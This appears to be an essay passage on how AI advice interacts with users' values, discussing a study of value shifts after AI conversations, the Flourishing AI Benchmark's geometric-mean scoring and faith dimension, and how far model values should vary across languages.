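Presenting several considerations can also influence people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for strangers, for example about a better job in a city where the stranger's partner didn't want to live. Some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The others read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations.

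Participants could move on from the conversations only after sending five messages or reaching a ten-minute limit. Afterward, they gave personal goals more weight relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost vanished after the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, and their values hadn't become detectably more alike. A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts.

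A shorter compromise is to give a recommendation and state the assumption behind it. A model could advise the user to keep the job for now and add that the answer would change if they consider living near their parents a duty. This adds one sentence and lets the user correct the assumption.

### A benchmark with one answer built in

Developers often improve models by testing them on benchmarks, so a benchmark's definition of a good life can shape the model's answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions about seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from VanderWeele's framework, which the Global Flourishing Study also uses. VanderWeele sees religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a part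 of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people active in a church tend to flourish more.

A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its seven dimension scores:

**Overall score** = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

Suppose a model scores 80 on everything except faith. The table shows how a low faith score affects the result.

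| Faith score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 40 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| 0 | 68.6 | 0.0 |

A model that gave excellent advice on everything else but scored zero on faith would get an overall score of zero. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that a high score in one area couldn't hide a low score in another. It also means a model can't treat faith as optional and still score well, whatever the user thinks about religion.

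In practice the effect is milder. OpenAI's o3 scored only 43 on faith but still had the highest overall score, 72, and would have scored 78 without that dimension. A reply about savings that has nothing to do with religion doesn't lower a model's faith score, because the judge models can mark it as irrelevant.

The faith score combines three parts in the same way. o3's weakness was mainly in how it gave advice. It answered 74% of the factual questions about religion correctly, but scored 43 for advice on spiritual questions and 25 for other advice the judges considered relevant to faith. The scoring rules award a point for strongly encouraging users to act in line with the dimension being scored, so a reply that leaves religious decisions to the user can lose marks. Cultural sensitivity also earns a point, while being concise earns a quarter of one.

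The character questions favour a particular culture more openly. About 22% of the whole benchmark consists of moral scenarios from an older test, and in the published example the model must judge what is wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of each dimension may vary between cultures and individuals, and that judge models trained mainly on English could skew the results towards Western ideas. The same scoring in Chinese and Arabic would reward equal attention to faith in both languages, although Chinese people rate religion as far less important than Egyptians do.

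### Justice, taste and priority

The case for one standard across languages is strongest on questions of justice, where the answer may harm someone other than the user. If a father asks whether to educate only his son, an answer adapted to local opinion could deprive his daughter of schooling without her consent. Adaptation is easier to defend on matters of taste and priority, such as how directly to raise a complaint or how much income to give up for time with family, because the user lives with many of the consequences and no general principle shows that everyone should choose alike.

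The same dilemma can be a matter of personal priorities or of justice. A man deciding whether to leave his job to care for his parents is setting his priorities. If he asks how to make his sister leave hers, the question is also whether he is treating her fairly. People also disagree about which dilemmas involve justice. Nearly everyone in China agrees that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and someone who takes that duty seriously may see the parents' claim as a matter of justice too.

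Anthropic isn't yet sure how much Claude's values should vary between languages, and it doesn't know what users of each language want. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, names qualities such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic's researchers think deciding this would require understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak each language.

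*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence about those views is scarce and reports a survey of people around the world about how AI should represent cultures and their values. Such surveys could show what most Hindi speakers want from a model, but a user who disagrees with them could still get advice suited to the majority.
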